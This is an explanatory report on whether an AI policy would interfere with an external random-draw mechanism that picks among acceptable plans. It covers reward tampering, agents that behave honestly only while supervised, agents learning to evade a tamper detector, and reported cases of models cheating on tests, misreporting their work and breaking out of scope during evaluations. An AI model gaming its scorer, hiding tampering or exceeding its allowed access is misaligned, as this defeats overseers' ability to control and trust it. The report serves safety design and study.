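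The commitment is useful as evidence when somebody doubts that the code was sound or that it generated the number only after freezing the list. If the firm could be certain of both, it wouldn't need the commitment. The commitment doesn't help if the policy can read the secret number, and whether it can depends on how well the firm isolates the machine that runs the draw.

A second machine can reduce that risk. Each machine picks a random number and publishes its hash. After the code freezes the list, both reveal their numbers, and the code adds them. Suppose there are 20 plans and the numbers are 17 and 9. The total is 26, which is 6 more than 20, so the code picks the sixth plan. As long as one number is random and stays secret until the list is final, all 20 plans are equally likely, even if the policy has read or chosen the other number in advance.

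### When one side can walk away

Adding a second machine brings back the problem of redraws. Whichever machine reveals its number last can work out the result first, and a machine under the policy's control could then fail in order to force a redraw. The same problem arises when two people toss a coin by telephone. If Alice hangs up whenever she has lost, and Bob agrees to toss again once, her chance of winning rises from 50% to 75%. Blum proposed a judge who could force the parties to finish.

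Without a judge, no protocol fully solves this. Cleve (1986), in *Limits on the Security of Coin Flips*, considered two parties who exchange messages over r rounds, where each must settle on a result even if the other quits. Cleve proved that one party can always bias the other's result just by choosing when to quit. If the two always agree when both are honest, the bias is at least

1 / (8r + 2)

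With one round, a cheater can raise a 50% chance to at least 60%. With 100 rounds, the guaranteed gain is only about 0.1 percentage points.

The proof is based on the result that each party would settle on if the other quit at that moment. These two results are independent before the parties exchange any messages and must agree by the end, so some message must make them more likely to agree. A party that can already work out its own result can use it to decide whether to send that message or quit. Cleve listed 4r + 1 simple ways of cheating like this and showed that their average bias reaches the limit, so at least one of them must reach it.

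For over twenty years, the best known protocols had much more bias than Cleve's minimum. They tossed many coins and took the majority result, so halving the bias required about four times as many rounds. Moran, Naor and Segev's *An Optimally Fair Coin Toss* describes a protocol whose bias is at most about twice Cleve's minimum when there are many rounds.

The firm can avoid the problem more easily than a divorced couple can, because it doesn't need to give the policy any part in the draw and can act as its own judge. It could keep sealed copies of both numbers and, after a crash, finish the draw with the same numbers and the same frozen list. Crashing the code would then only delay the result. The firm could also use several machines, since Moran and colleagues note that completely fair protocols exist when a majority of the parties are honest. This would take at least three machines, preferably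 running different software, because a flaw they all shared could give the policy a majority.

### Public randomness

Alternatively, the firm could take its random numbers from a public source called a randomness beacon. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs one and suggests using it to choose officials for financial audits or to assign court cases to judges. The aim is to stop auditors from rigging the selection and the people they audit from knowing it in advance. An external mechanism needs much the same protection from the policy it constrains.

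According to NIST's *Interoperable Randomness Beacons*, a prototype publishes 512 random bits every 60 seconds. Each release has a number, a time stamp and a digital signature, and includes a hash of the previous one, so even NIST couldn't secretly change an old value.

Someone who controlled a beacon could still know its next value early. Another beacon, from a group called the League of Entropy, combines contributions from several organizations so that none of them can control the output, as Verdict reported. Help Net Security's *CURBy* describes one that uses quantum physics to certify where its random bits came from. A firm can also combine several beacons, but the operator of one could then wait to see the others' values and choose its own to get the total it wanted. NIST guards against this by having each release commit to the random value in the next one.

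The timing of the draw matters because beacon values are public. If the rule used the latest value at the moment of submission, a policy with 20 plans on its list could wait for a minute in which its favourite won, which would take about 20 minutes on average. The rule has to name a future release, such as the one at 12:05 for a list that the code freezes at noon. Brandão (2021) points out in *Randomness Beacon Applications* that a publicly checkable draw also needs an exact description of every step after the random value arrives. For the electricity plans, that would include how the code orders the list, merges duplicates, turns 512 bits into a position, and responds if the winning plan fails.

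## Does the policy have a reason to interfere, and can that reason be removed?

Training gives the policy a reason to interfere with the mechanism whenever interfering would raise its reward. Developers can remove much of this reason by changing what they reward and how the policy learns from the reward. But a policy can also have goals from earlier training, and a better reward may not change them.

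### When the chosen action isn't the one that happens

The standard theory of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) describes it as a Markov decision process. At each step the system is in some state, takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. The theory assumes that the action the system chooses is the one carried out. That assumption fails with an external mechanism, because the policy may write 50 proposals and the selection code then picks one.

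Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, extend the theory to cover such cases. Their modified-action Markov decision process adds one element, a rule

P_A(a | π, s)

which gives the probability that action a happens in state s when the policy is π. Without any modification, this is simply the policy's own probability of choosing a. The rule can depend on the whole policy, not just on what it does in the current state. It can therefore represent a supervisor who tests the policy in a simulation, or examines its inner workings, before letting it go ahead.

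For the electricity plans, the state is the firm's request and everything else about the situation, the action is the plan that somebody carries out, and P_A is the mechanism. Suppose the policy writes its proposals independently, with probability π(a) of writing plan a each time. If at least one proposal passes, the chance that an acceptable plan a wins is

π(a) / (total probability that π gives to acceptable plans)

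Langlois and Everitt use the same formula for a simple constraint on actions. The threshold determines which plans can be selected, but how likely each of those plans is depends on the policy's own tendencies.

They distinguish two ways in which training might teach a policy to get around a modification:

- An **adversarial policy incentive** favours getting around it in the current step. The policy might choose actions that don't trigger a constraint, or learn to look more trustworthy to an inspector than it is.
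- An **adversarial state incentive** favours steering the world towards states where the modification is weaker, for example by hiding from a supervisor or disabling an off switch.

The first incentive could lead the policy to fill the list with one favoured plan, or to word that plan to impress the scorer. The second could lead it to submit weak plans for four months to bring the threshold down, or to favour a plan that happens to give it access to the server where the selection code runs. "Incentive" here describes what a training method tends to produce, so the policy doesn't have to want anything.

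### Which training methods create these incentives?

The most direct method, used by evolution strategies and genetic algorithms, tries variations on a policy and keeps those that earn the most reward. These algorithms treat everything between the policy and the reward as a black box, so the mechanism is part of what the policy adapts to, and both incentives are possible.

Q-learning works differently. It keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward that will follow from action a in state s. After each step, it moves the estimate towards

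reward + γ × max Q(s′, a′)

where s′ is the next state, the maximum is over every action a′ available there, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The mechanism doesn't appear anywhere in this formula. The estimates are for actions that really happen, and the maximum assumes that the policy will be free to take the best action next time. Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning therefore settles on the policy that would be best if nobody modified its actions. It has neither incentive.

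A method called Sarsa replaces the maximum with the estimate for one next action. When something modifies the policy's actions, that next action can be defined in two ways. "Virtual" Sarsa uses the action the policy would choose, so it ignores modifications, as Q-learning does. "Empirical" Sarsa uses the action that is actually taken, so it accounts for what the mechanism will do in later steps, but not in the current one.

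| Training method | Adversarial policy incentive | Adversarial state incentive |
|---|---|---|
| Direct reward maximization | Possible | Possible |
| Q-learning | No | No |
| Virtual Sarsa | No | No |
| Empirical Sarsa | No | Possible |

An electricity policy trained with empirical Sarsa might learn to bring down next month's threshold, but it wouldn't learn to get around this month's.

The proofs for Q-learning and Sarsa apply to small problems where the system can keep a separate estimate for every state and action, and where it tries every action in every state again and again. A mechanism can easily break the second condition, because the system never carries out a plan that never passes the threshold, and so learns nothing about that plan's value.

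### Passing the test and cheating afterwards

Langlois and Everitt tested these predictions in a toy environment. The agent chooses whether to do a task in a simulation or for real, and 10% of the time it gets the opposite of what it chose. In either place it can complete the task honestly or exploit a flaw in the reward. Honest completion earns 0 in the simulation and 2 for real, and the exploit earns one point more in each case. Before the agent acts for real, a supervisor checks what it would do in the simulation. If it would use the exploit there, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent loses 3 points.

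Each method led to the same behaviour in all 100 training runs. The average rewards below follow from the rules.

| Training method | Chooses | In the simulation | For real | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, virtual Sarsa | Real | Exploits | Tries to exploit, supervisor aborts | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit, supervisor aborts | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategy | Real | Completes | Exploits | 2.7 |
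| None (an honest policy, for comparison) | Real | Completes | Completes | 1.8 |

Q-learning keeps getting caught because it attributes the 3-point loss to aborting, the action that was carried out, rather than to the exploit it chose. Empirical Sarsa accounts for the supervisor's intervention and stays in the simulation. The evolution strategy finds the highest-scoring behaviour, which is to act honestly when the supervisor is checking and cheat otherwise. An electricity policy would be doing the same thing if it submitted all 1,000 plans during testing and a trimmed list afterwards, and it could learn to do so from reward alone.

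Langlois and Everitt suggest that Q-learning and virtual Sarsa may be the best choices here, even though they receive the least reward, because they make the flaw in the reward obvious to the supervisor.

But a method that ignores interruptions also ignores damage to itself. In another environment, the agent could drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its movements became random. In a third, it could disable its own off switch. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa did not disable the switch, but they drank the whisky. Empirical Sarsa and the evolution strategy avoided the whisky but disabled the switch.

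The designer can sometimes control whether Q-learning accounts for the whisky's effect by choosing which move to record in the training data. If the data record the move the agent chose, instead of the random move the whisky produced, the whisky's effect becomes part of the environment and Q-learning learns to avoid the whisky.

Unfortunately, the same choice probably works against an external mechanism. A language model outputs the list of proposals, so it is natural to train it by treating the whole list as its action and the result of the draw as a consequence. The mechanism is then part of the environment, and even a policy trained with Q-learning would learn to take it into account. Developers also commonly train language models with policy gradients, which make an output more probable when a high reward follows it. This amounts to direct reward maximization in small steps, so both incentives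 are likely to apply.

There is some evidence that trained agents find ways around a filter. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) trained a filter to imitate a human who blocked dangerous moves in Atari games. In Road Runner, the filter cut the death rate about 50-fold but not to zero, because the agent found situations that the filter misjudged. In Pong, where dangerous moves were much easier to recognize, the filter worked even against an agent that had previously learned to seek them out.

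### Training a language model to suit its selector

Developers already train language models to work well with a selector, for reasons unrelated to evading it. In best-of-n selection, a model writes n answers and a verifier, usually another model, picks the one it rates highest. In *Inference-Aware Fine-Tuning for Best-of-N Sampling in Large Language Models*, Chow, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2024) trained a small model through this process, so that it learned from the answer the verifier picked. With 32 answers per problem, its accuracy on a mathematics benchmark rose from 26.8% to 30.8%.

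The model seems to have adapted to that particular verifier. Chow and colleagues found it critical to train with the same verifier that would later select the answer. Versions that learned from the correct answers instead gained much less when the verifier chose. One of those versions raised the chance that at least one of the 32 answers was right from 60% to 67%. The version trained with the verifier barely changed this figure, but it became better at writing lists from which this verifier would pick a right answer. Some of its gain was ordinary improvement, though, since its accuracy with a single answer also rose, from 22% to 26%.

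This kind of training is now a textbook method. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) presents it as an alternative to distillation, which trains a model to produce the selected answers without a selector.

A threshold followed by a random draw would teach a policy something different. Suppose the policy writes N independent proposals, each with probability p of passing, and earns nothing if none passes. Then

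expected reward = (1 − (1 − p)^N) × (average reward of its passing plans)

Drawing at random from the passing plans discourages variety, because any mediocre plan might be picked and so lowers the average reward. Best-of-n selection has the opposite effect, because only the best answer counts. Suppose the reward is the percentage of electricity saved, and the policy is equally likely to write a plan that saves 12% and one that saves 30%. Its average reward is 21, which it can raise to 30 by never writing the 12% plan. If the 30% plan is the harmful one, training has turned the mechanism back into a maximizer without any tampering.

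The firm could avoid this by giving a flat reward, such as one point if the winning plan passes, however much it saves. This would give the policy no reason to favour one passing plan over another. A flat reward wouldn't encourage variety either, so the list might still turn out narrow by accident. It would also still reward the policy for getting a bad plan past the scorer.

Alternatively, the firm could finish training before it installs the mechanism and never train on the results. The mechanism would then create no training incentive, but the policy couldn't learn from its mistakes.

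### Tampering with the scorer, or with what it reads

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) examines when a system that maximizes reward has a reason to tamper with that reward. It distinguishes tampering with the reward function itself from input tampering, which leaves the function alone but feeds it false information. For example, a self-driving car might find a GPS bug that makes it appear to have arrived.

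Both problems can arise if the firm trains its policy on the scorer's output. The policy could tamper with the function by editing the scorer, lowering the threshold, or distorting the data the firm uses to update them. It could tamper with the input by writing misleading proposals or falsifying the electricity meter's readings.

Their method of analysis is the causal influence diagram, a map of causes and effects. Squares stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for its rewards and circles for everything else. Arrows lead from causes to effects, except that an arrow into a decision shows what the agent knows when it decides. Causing an event is an "instrumental goal" if the agent can cause it and doing so would increase its reward. So an agent can have an instrumental goal to influence something only if a path of arrows leads from one of its decisions, through that thing, to a reward. For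 the electricity policy there are at least two such paths:

decision → electricity saved → reward

decision → scorer's code → reward

The firm wants the policy to use only the first path. Everitt and colleagues look for designs that keep that path and remove the second. If the diagram has no second path, the instrumental goal can't exist. A second path doesn't prove that the goal exists, since an arrow shows only that an influence is possible.

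The running example is a grid where an agent should bring diamonds to a goal area. Its reward function mistakenly rewards rocks at first. Walking past the user corrects the mistake, but certain squares let the agent change the reward function itself. An ordinary reward maximizer uses those squares to make the function reward both rocks and diamonds, then collects both.

### Judging the future by today's scorer

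One remedy is to have the agent judge every future by its current reward function, including futures in which that function has changed. Suppose the policy considers editing the scorer to give every plan full marks. The building would still use as much electricity as before, so the edit would not improve that future's score under the current scorer.

The agent's incentives also depend on what it expects its later self to do. If it expects to follow whatever reward function it has by then, it has a reason to protect the current one, even from legitimate corrections. In the grid, such an agent avoids the user and gathers rocks. An electricity policy that planned this way might resist the firm's attempts to fix a faulty scorer. But if the agent plans as though it will keep pursuing its current function even after that function is changed, it has no reason to change or protect it. In the grid,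 this agent lets the user correct it and gathers diamonds as intended.

The result of Everitt and colleagues assumes, among other things, that the reward function is private, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's own actions. An external mechanism breaks this assumption because the selection code uses the scorer and threshold to decide which plan happens. Suppose today's reward is the percentage saved. Raising the threshold to 30% would make the best-saving plan win every time, and today's scorer would rate that result highly. The policy would therefore still have a reason to tamper with the threshold, but by raising it instead of lowering it. A flat reward helps here too, because a policy whose plans already pass would gain nothing from a different threshold.

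Another remedy is to make sure that the agent's actions can't change what it is ultimately rewarded for. Everitt and colleagues describe two versions.

In direct learning, the agent tries to satisfy what the user really wants and treats feedback as evidence of it, so faking the evidence would only mislead the agent. But the designer has to specify how feedback relates to the user's wishes, and if that specification is wrong, the agent may dismiss a genuine correction. An agent seeking better evidence might also get it in unwelcome ways, such as interrogating the user.

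In the counterfactual version, the agent pursues the reward function the user would have ended up with if the agent had followed a fixed, safe course of action. The firm could apply this to a moving threshold by estimating where the threshold would be if the policy had submitted the same standard list every month. Weak submissions wouldn't lower that estimate. However, basing the threshold on the engineers' own results is simpler and achieves much the same thing.

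### Judging plans by what the policy believes

Neither remedy stops input tampering, since an intact scorer can still receive a false reading from the meter. A reward function based on the agent's full history of actions and observations could in principle withhold reward from an agent that had interfered with the meter. Everitt and colleagues show that such a function exists whenever some fixed behaviour would reliably do the task. But the function in their proof rewards only that exact behaviour, and anyone who could write it could program the behaviour directly.

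The firm could instead base the reward on the policy's own beliefs about the world. A policy that has falsified the meter still believes that the building is using as much power as before, so the false reading would earn it no reward. To deal with misleading proposals, the firm would likewise score what the policy expects a plan to do and ignore how persuasively it describes the plan.

This requires the firm to read the policy's beliefs correctly. If the scorer misreads some beliefs, the policy can earn a high score by holding them. The format of the beliefs can also change as the policy learns. If the policy represents 90% confidence in one outcome as (0.9, 0.1) and later as (0.1, 0.9), a scorer that expects the old format will reward the opposite of what the firm wants. Everitt and colleagues leave open whether training can make beliefs transparent enough.

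### Learning about a plan from somewhere else

Another approach is to change where the feedback comes from. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns the reward of a state only by being in it, so it has no independent way to check the reward it observes in a corrupt state. Everitt and colleagues' 2017 paper gives the example of a robot that short-circuits its sensor in the shower. The paper calls feedback "decoupled" when the agent can also learn about a state while it is in a different one.

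The paper proves that this can solve the problem completely. Suppose corruption affects at most q of the places from which the agent can observe rewards. The agent can learn the true reward of every state if it can observe each state either from a place known to be safe or from more than 2q places. With q = 3, for example, seven places are enough, because at least four of the observations are correct and a majority vote gives the true reward.

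The theorem guarantees success in a finite time, but this could be enormous. In the proof, the agent wanders at random until it has made every observation. For 100 states, ten possible actions and an average of up to five steps between any two states, the upper limit is about 2 × 10^17 steps. A sensible search would presumably be much faster.

For an external mechanism, the more serious problem is the assumption that corruption depends on where the observer is, not on what it observes. The assumption holds for a broken sensor or a hacked scorer. The firm could run seven scorers on separate machines, and a policy that had corrupted three of them would still be outvoted. But the assumption fails for a misleading proposal, because every scorer reads the same text. If the text fools one scorer, it may well fool all seven, especially if they are similar models.

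### Decoupled approval

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) turns this idea into a practical two-part training method.

The first is approval, where a supervisor scores each action for its overall merit, including long-term effects, and the agent learns to take whichever action would score highest now. It has no incentive to set up opportunities for later tampering, because later scores don't count towards the current choice.

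The second is decoupling. At each step the agent picks two actions independently from the same policy. It carries out one and only asks the supervisor about the other, then learns from the answer.

Suppose an agent can either work honestly, which deserves a score of 1, or tamper, which deserves 0 but adds 10 to the next score the agent sees. The agent currently does each half the time. In ordinary training, it sees a score of 1 after working and 10 after tampering, so it learns to tamper. With decoupling, half of the scores it gets when it asks about either action include the extra 10, because the agent was tampering when it asked. Working then averages 6 and tampering averages 5, so working is still ahead by 1, as it would be without corruption.

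The general proof for policy gradients is short. Let δ(k) be the true score of the action k that the agent asks about, c the corruption, and g(k) the direction of change that would make k more probable. The average update is

E[(δ(k) + c) × g(k)] = E[δ(k) × g(k)] + E[c] × E[g(k)]

The last term splits into a product of two averages because the agent chose k independently of the action that caused the corruption. The average of g(k) is always zero, since the actions can't all become more probable at once. So the corruption has no effect on the average update.

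This assumes that corruption adds the same amount to the score whatever the agent asks about. Uesato and colleagues think the assumption is too strong for many real settings. It fails for "self-aggrandizing" actions, which raise the score only when the agent asks about those same actions.

The method was tested in REALab (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), a simulated 3D world where the agent can physically interfere with its own feedback. The feedback is stored as the distance between two blocks, which the agent can push, carry or throw like any other object. Moving one block corrupts the next reading, and moving the other also corrupts every reading after that. In the main task, the agent should collect small apples worth 1 point each, then unlock a door to reach a large apple worth 10.

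| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval (Q-learning) | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval (Q-learning) | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval (policy gradients) | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval (policy gradients) | 6% | 13.7 |
| Secure rewards, for comparison | 6% | 14.8 |

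The agent with secure rewards had nothing to gain from moving the blocks, so its 6% tampering is presumably accidental. One version of decoupled approval did equally well. Most of the improvement over ordinary training came from approval alone, and decoupling cut the remaining tampering by more than half. Agents with approval but no decoupling didn't look for the blocks, but they tampered when they came across them on the way to the apples.

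The results average only two training runs per method. The supervisor was a neural network trained on the true rewards, so its scores may have been better than a human's would be. Scoring actions that never happen could also be harder for people, who have to imagine the consequences.

An external mechanism already has part of this protection. It scores plans before anyone carries them out, so a plan can't raise its own score through its effects. But an earlier plan could still have corrupted the scorer, or the policy could interfere with the scorer while writing plans. The firm could reduce the incentive for this by having the policy write two lists of plans independently, carrying out a plan from one list and training only on the scores of the other. A plan that added 10 points to every later score would then gain nothing.

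Decoupling doesn't help against misleading text. Such text raises the score of only the proposal that contains it, so it is self-aggrandizing.

### Goals from elsewhere

All these results concern what training rewards. Everitt and colleagues (2021) say they deal only with outer alignment, which is whether training rewards the right thing, and not with inner alignment, which is whether the trained system pursues what training rewarded. Uesato and colleagues leave open whether an agent could still tend to tamper after deployment, even if well-designed checks prevented it from tampering during training.

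This is a large gap for a language model, because the firm doesn't train its policy from scratch. The policy may already have been trained on a huge number of coding tasks, and editing the tests may have earned a reward in some of them. It might then edit the scorer for the electricity plans, even though nothing in the firm's own training encouraged that. Or it might have a longer-term goal, such as getting control of the building's systems. A flat reward, a threshold that the policy can't influence and decoupled approval would all leave this goal in place.

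The indifference that Q-learning produces also covers only what the system learned from its rewards. A policy with enough situational awareness could learn about the mechanism by reading the firm's documentation. If it had its own reason to influence the draw, it wouldn't need to learn one from its rewards.

Removing the training incentive is still worthwhile. Otherwise, each time the policy tricks the mechanism, training makes it more likely to do so again, and even a policy that started with no tendency to interfere with the mechanism could become skilled at getting around it.

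### Should the design rely on defeating the policy?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, thinks a design is already in trouble if its safety depends on the AI failing to get what it wants. Arbital's *Non-adversarial principle*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, states that the operators and the AI should never come into conflict by design. If an AI has an off switch, the designer should first ask how to make the AI want the switch to exist, and only then how to guard it.

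The argument is that if a system searches for ways to cause harm, its designers chose to run that search. If they rely on the search finding nothing, they have to anticipate every method the system might consider, and a very capable system may consider methods that no human would think of. Even if the search finds nothing, it wastes computing power. The entry compares this to building a toaster with a heating element and then adding a small refrigerator to cool the toast.

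Everitt and colleagues similarly doubt that isolating or encrypting the reward process will protect it indefinitely as systems become more capable, so they concentrate on incentives.

The entry lists what the principle would require for an off switch, and the list adapts easily to an external mechanism:

- The policy accepts that the mechanism exists and that chance will choose among the acceptable plans.
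- It doesn't try to influence where the firm sets the threshold, in either direction.
- It doesn't try to influence the draw, or to persuade anyone to repeat it.
- Once a plan has won, it doesn't pursue a different one by another route.

The entry calls guaranteeing all of this a major open problem, because blocking one form of interference tends to produce another. If the firm penalizes the policy for editing the selection code, a policy that still prefers a particular plan has a reason to persuade a manager to order a redraw. If the firm also penalizes persuasion, the policy has a reason to get another program to do the persuading.

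The entry also discusses an AI that never thinks about its off switch. Q-learning's indifference to modifications is a simple version of this. But keeping the switch out of an AI's thinking seems hard if the AI builds a general model of the world, because an accurate model would include the switch.

An external satisficing mechanism doesn't necessarily break the principle. It was originally meant to guard against errors in the score, and a policy that honestly submitted every plan it could think of would have no conflict with the draw. The conflict arises when the policy is trying to get the highest-scoring plan, or another plan it prefers, and the firm relies on chance to stop it. A related entry suggests asking what an AI would do if it suddenly became all-powerful. The firm could ask a milder version, whether it would be comfortable letting the policy pick the plan itself.

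The firm probably doesn't know whether most capable policies have a reason to interfere. The main reply to the principle is that, as long as nobody can verify a policy's motives, refusing to run any policy that might be hostile would mean running none. An outer safeguard reduces the damage if the firm has misjudged a policy. Shah and colleagues' advice to treat the AI as an untrusted insider follows this reasoning.

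The two views are closer than they look, because the principle allows for safeguards as a fallback. Nuclear power plants have containment shells, although nobody intends the core to melt down. The entry similarly recommends keeping an AI under development off the internet, however safe it seems. The views differ mainly on how much to rely on the fallback, and this difference matters most when the firm catches the policy interfering.

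In Yudkowsky's view, an attempt to interfere shows that a basic assumption was wrong, so the firm should stop and find out which one rather than block that particular trick and carry on. Suppose each attempt by a hostile policy to get around the mechanism has a 10% chance of success, and the firm notices every failed attempt. If the firm shuts the policy down after the first failure, the policy succeeds 10% of the time. If the firm instead blocks each failed trick and carries on, and the chance stays at 10%, the policy has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts.

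Penalizing the policy when a detector catches it tampering can be worse still, because the policy may learn to evade the detector. The tampering detector in REALab caught all tampering by an agent that hadn't trained against it. When Uesato and colleagues used the detector to penalize an agent during training, the agent learned to move the two blocks alternately, a little at a time, and in 46% of episodes it tampered without setting off the detector. They point out that developers could instead use a detector to decide whether to deploy a system. That only works if the system hasn't learned to evade the detector, so the firm should keep at least one detector out of training.

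## How often do current AI models interfere with the code that scores them?

Published rates range from 0% to 100%, depending on the model and what the test counts as interference. Most current models sometimes try to get a score by forbidden means, especially when a task is very hard or impossible. Few studies separately report how often a model edits the scorer itself.

### What counts as interference

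An AI policy that overstates an electricity plan's savings gets a better score than the plan deserves, but it doesn't change the scorer. A policy interferes with the mechanism itself if it lowers the threshold, or if it breaks out of its sandbox (the closed-off environment where it should be working) to reach the machine that makes the draw. A better scorer might catch the overstatement but wouldn't help against the interference.

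Studies often count both as "reward hacking", along with looking up answers that the model was supposed to work out. So a high rate of reward hacking doesn't necessarily mean that a model often interferes with the code that scores it.

Studies also differ in how they count interference. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a test of long engineering tasks, counts an attempt only if the model takes action and the commands themselves show the purpose. It includes attempts that were blocked or that the model later reversed, but records false claims of success separately. Language models read every run, and people checked each finding by hand, but eleven cases were still too borderline to count. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of such evaluations, warns against pooling rates from different studies, because the rates depend heavily on the task and on how much of the scoring code the model can see.

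Shah and colleagues cite an experiment in which models went from flattery to altering their own reward code. It comes from *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), an early study by Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. The researchers had deliberately taught the models the earlier steps, so the experiment showed that minor gaming can lead to tampering, but it did not measure how often ordinary models tamper. Later studies mostly measure models that nobody deliberately trained to misbehave.

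### Coding and tool use

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) gave models tool-use tasks and recorded how often they exploited a weakness in the set-up. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 never did, and OpenAI's GPT-4o did so 0.9% of the time. DeepSeek-R1-Zero had the highest rate, 13.9%. The related model DeepSeek-V3, which had less reinforcement learning, had a rate of 0.6%. This difference fits the theory that training creates the incentive, but it comes from only one pair of models.

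DeepSeek-R1-Zero and OpenAI's o1 sometimes tried to succeed at a task by changing its constraints, especially on the harder versions. Changing a task's constraints is fairly close to lowering a threshold.

*EvilGenie* (2025) found reward hacking by all three commercial coding agents it tested, and far more on ambiguous problems. None of the agents modified the test file on the nine ambiguous problems. This is one of the few results that count edits to the scorer separately from other reward hacking, but nine problems are too few to prove much. An agent that edited the file on a quarter of problems would still have about an 8% chance of leaving it unchanged on all nine.

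A model's rate on one test is also a poor guide to its rate on another. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) planted flaws in 21 text-based games and ran each model five times on each game. How often a model exploited one type of flaw did not predict how often it exploited others, and rates varied widely even within a type because some flaws were easier to find. A firm therefore couldn't rely on a low rate from a coding benchmark when deciding how well to guard its selection code.

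Models seem much more likely to try to cheat when a problem is hard. In *Coding or Cheating?* (2026), which didn't cover OpenAI's GPT models, nearly every model tried to obtain the answer instead of deriving it, and the attempts were concentrated on the hardest problems. The paper's explanation is that models learned to do this in training environments that leaked answers, then kept trying it in environments that didn't.

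### When there is no honest way to succeed

Anthropic also tests models on tasks that are impossible to complete honestly, sometimes with an added instruction not to hack. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of its results for Claude Mythos Preview, gives these rates:

| Impossible task | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Coding, no added instruction | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Coding, with the instruction | 37.5% | 20.0% |
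| Operating a computer, no added instruction | 24.0% | 13.3% |
| Operating a computer, with the instruction | 31.6% | 3.8% |

The newer model hacked less in every case, and an explicit instruction not to hack reduced its hacking more. But one coding run in five still ended in a hack despite the instruction. For Opus 4.6, the rate on computer tasks was higher with the instruction, perhaps by chance.

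An external mechanism can accidentally set an impossible task. If no feasible electricity plan saves 10%, an honest policy has nothing acceptable to submit. These results suggest that the policy may be most likely to inflate an estimate or interfere with the threshold in that situation. The firm could reduce the incentive to cheat by accepting "no plan passes" as a legitimate answer, but it would then have to watch for a policy that withholds passing plans to get the threshold lowered.

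### Evidence from training

The largest samples come from training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, the safety report published with the model, describes how a second model searched training episodes for attempts by Mythos 5.1 to get answers or hidden tests from outside the task's materials. The second model also judged whether each attempt had earned a reward.

On a large group of coding environments, Mythos 5.1 cheated and was rewarded for it in about 0.06% of episodes, compared with 0.12% to 0.44% for earlier Claude models, from Opus 4.6 to Fable 5. Attempts were far more common: on the environments that Mythos 5.1 shared with the most recent of those models, every model attempted to cheat in roughly 20% to 28% of episodes, and Mythos 5.1 had the lowest rate.

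So the low success rate probably has more to do with how well Anthropic built the environments than with the models' restraint. A rate of 0.06% is still 600 rewarded episodes in every million, and each one slightly reinforces the behaviour. But the rate for Mythos 5.1 stayed roughly level during training, so there was no sign that this reinforcement was compounding.

On the shared environments, Mythos 5.1's final report contradicted what it had done in 0.18% of episodes, compared with 0.59% for Opus 4.6. This is the closest measure to misleading a scorer. The search flagged only clear-cut cases, so the true rates are probably higher.

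Results were much worse on tasks where the model operates a computer through its graphical interface. Some training tasks showed a login screen without supplying a login, and rewarded models that got past it. Anthropic then built new tasks with the same obstacle, and every production Claude model tried to get past the login in 100% of runs. In around 20% of runs, Mythos 5.1 interfered more seriously with its environment.

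Anthropic also used new tasks to test for other kinds of hacking it had seen in training, including tampering with the software around a task. Mythos 5.1 hacked in about 15% of runs on them. An audit found that around half of the computer-use environments encouraged or allowed hacking, and Anthropic withdrew them from future training until it could improve them.

Anthropic had missed these openings partly because it had checked the environments with older models, which couldn't find some of them. Similarly, a firm that tested an external mechanism's selection code against last year's policy would know little about how well the code would resist this year's.

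### Leaving the sandbox

UK AISI tests models on hacking tasks, with rules about what they may attack. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as pursuing a goal through a shortcut that is out of scope or against the rules. All five models it examined tried this in some runs, though nobody had prompted them to. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* lists the rates:

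| Model | Runs with an attempt to cheat |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

GPT-5.4's figure is 67 of 475 runs, so the smaller gaps in the table could easily be due to chance. All of the figures are minimum estimates because the automated monitor may have missed some cases. Many attempts were just online searches for a solution, but others targeted the evaluation software or the system running the model. AISI found no clear link between a model's capability and its rate of cheating, and thinks the details of training matter a lot.

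In one case, a configuration error had made the task impossible, and the model tried to get into AISI's own evaluation systems. It failed, but AISI believes the attempt could have worked against less secure systems.

Asking a model afterwards is an unreliable way to find out what it did. The models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning is also unreliable, because Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning about the action in 87% of the cases where it cheated.

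A separate set of AISI tests had more serious results. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, or 21%, and its actions affected real people and organizations. With so few runs, the underlying rate could be from about 11% to 35%. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, and the safeguards that normally limit hacking were off. Across the whole set of tests, seven models went out of scope in ten of 122 runs, according to Lagonsin's *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions* (2026), and Mythos 5 accounted for nine of those ten.

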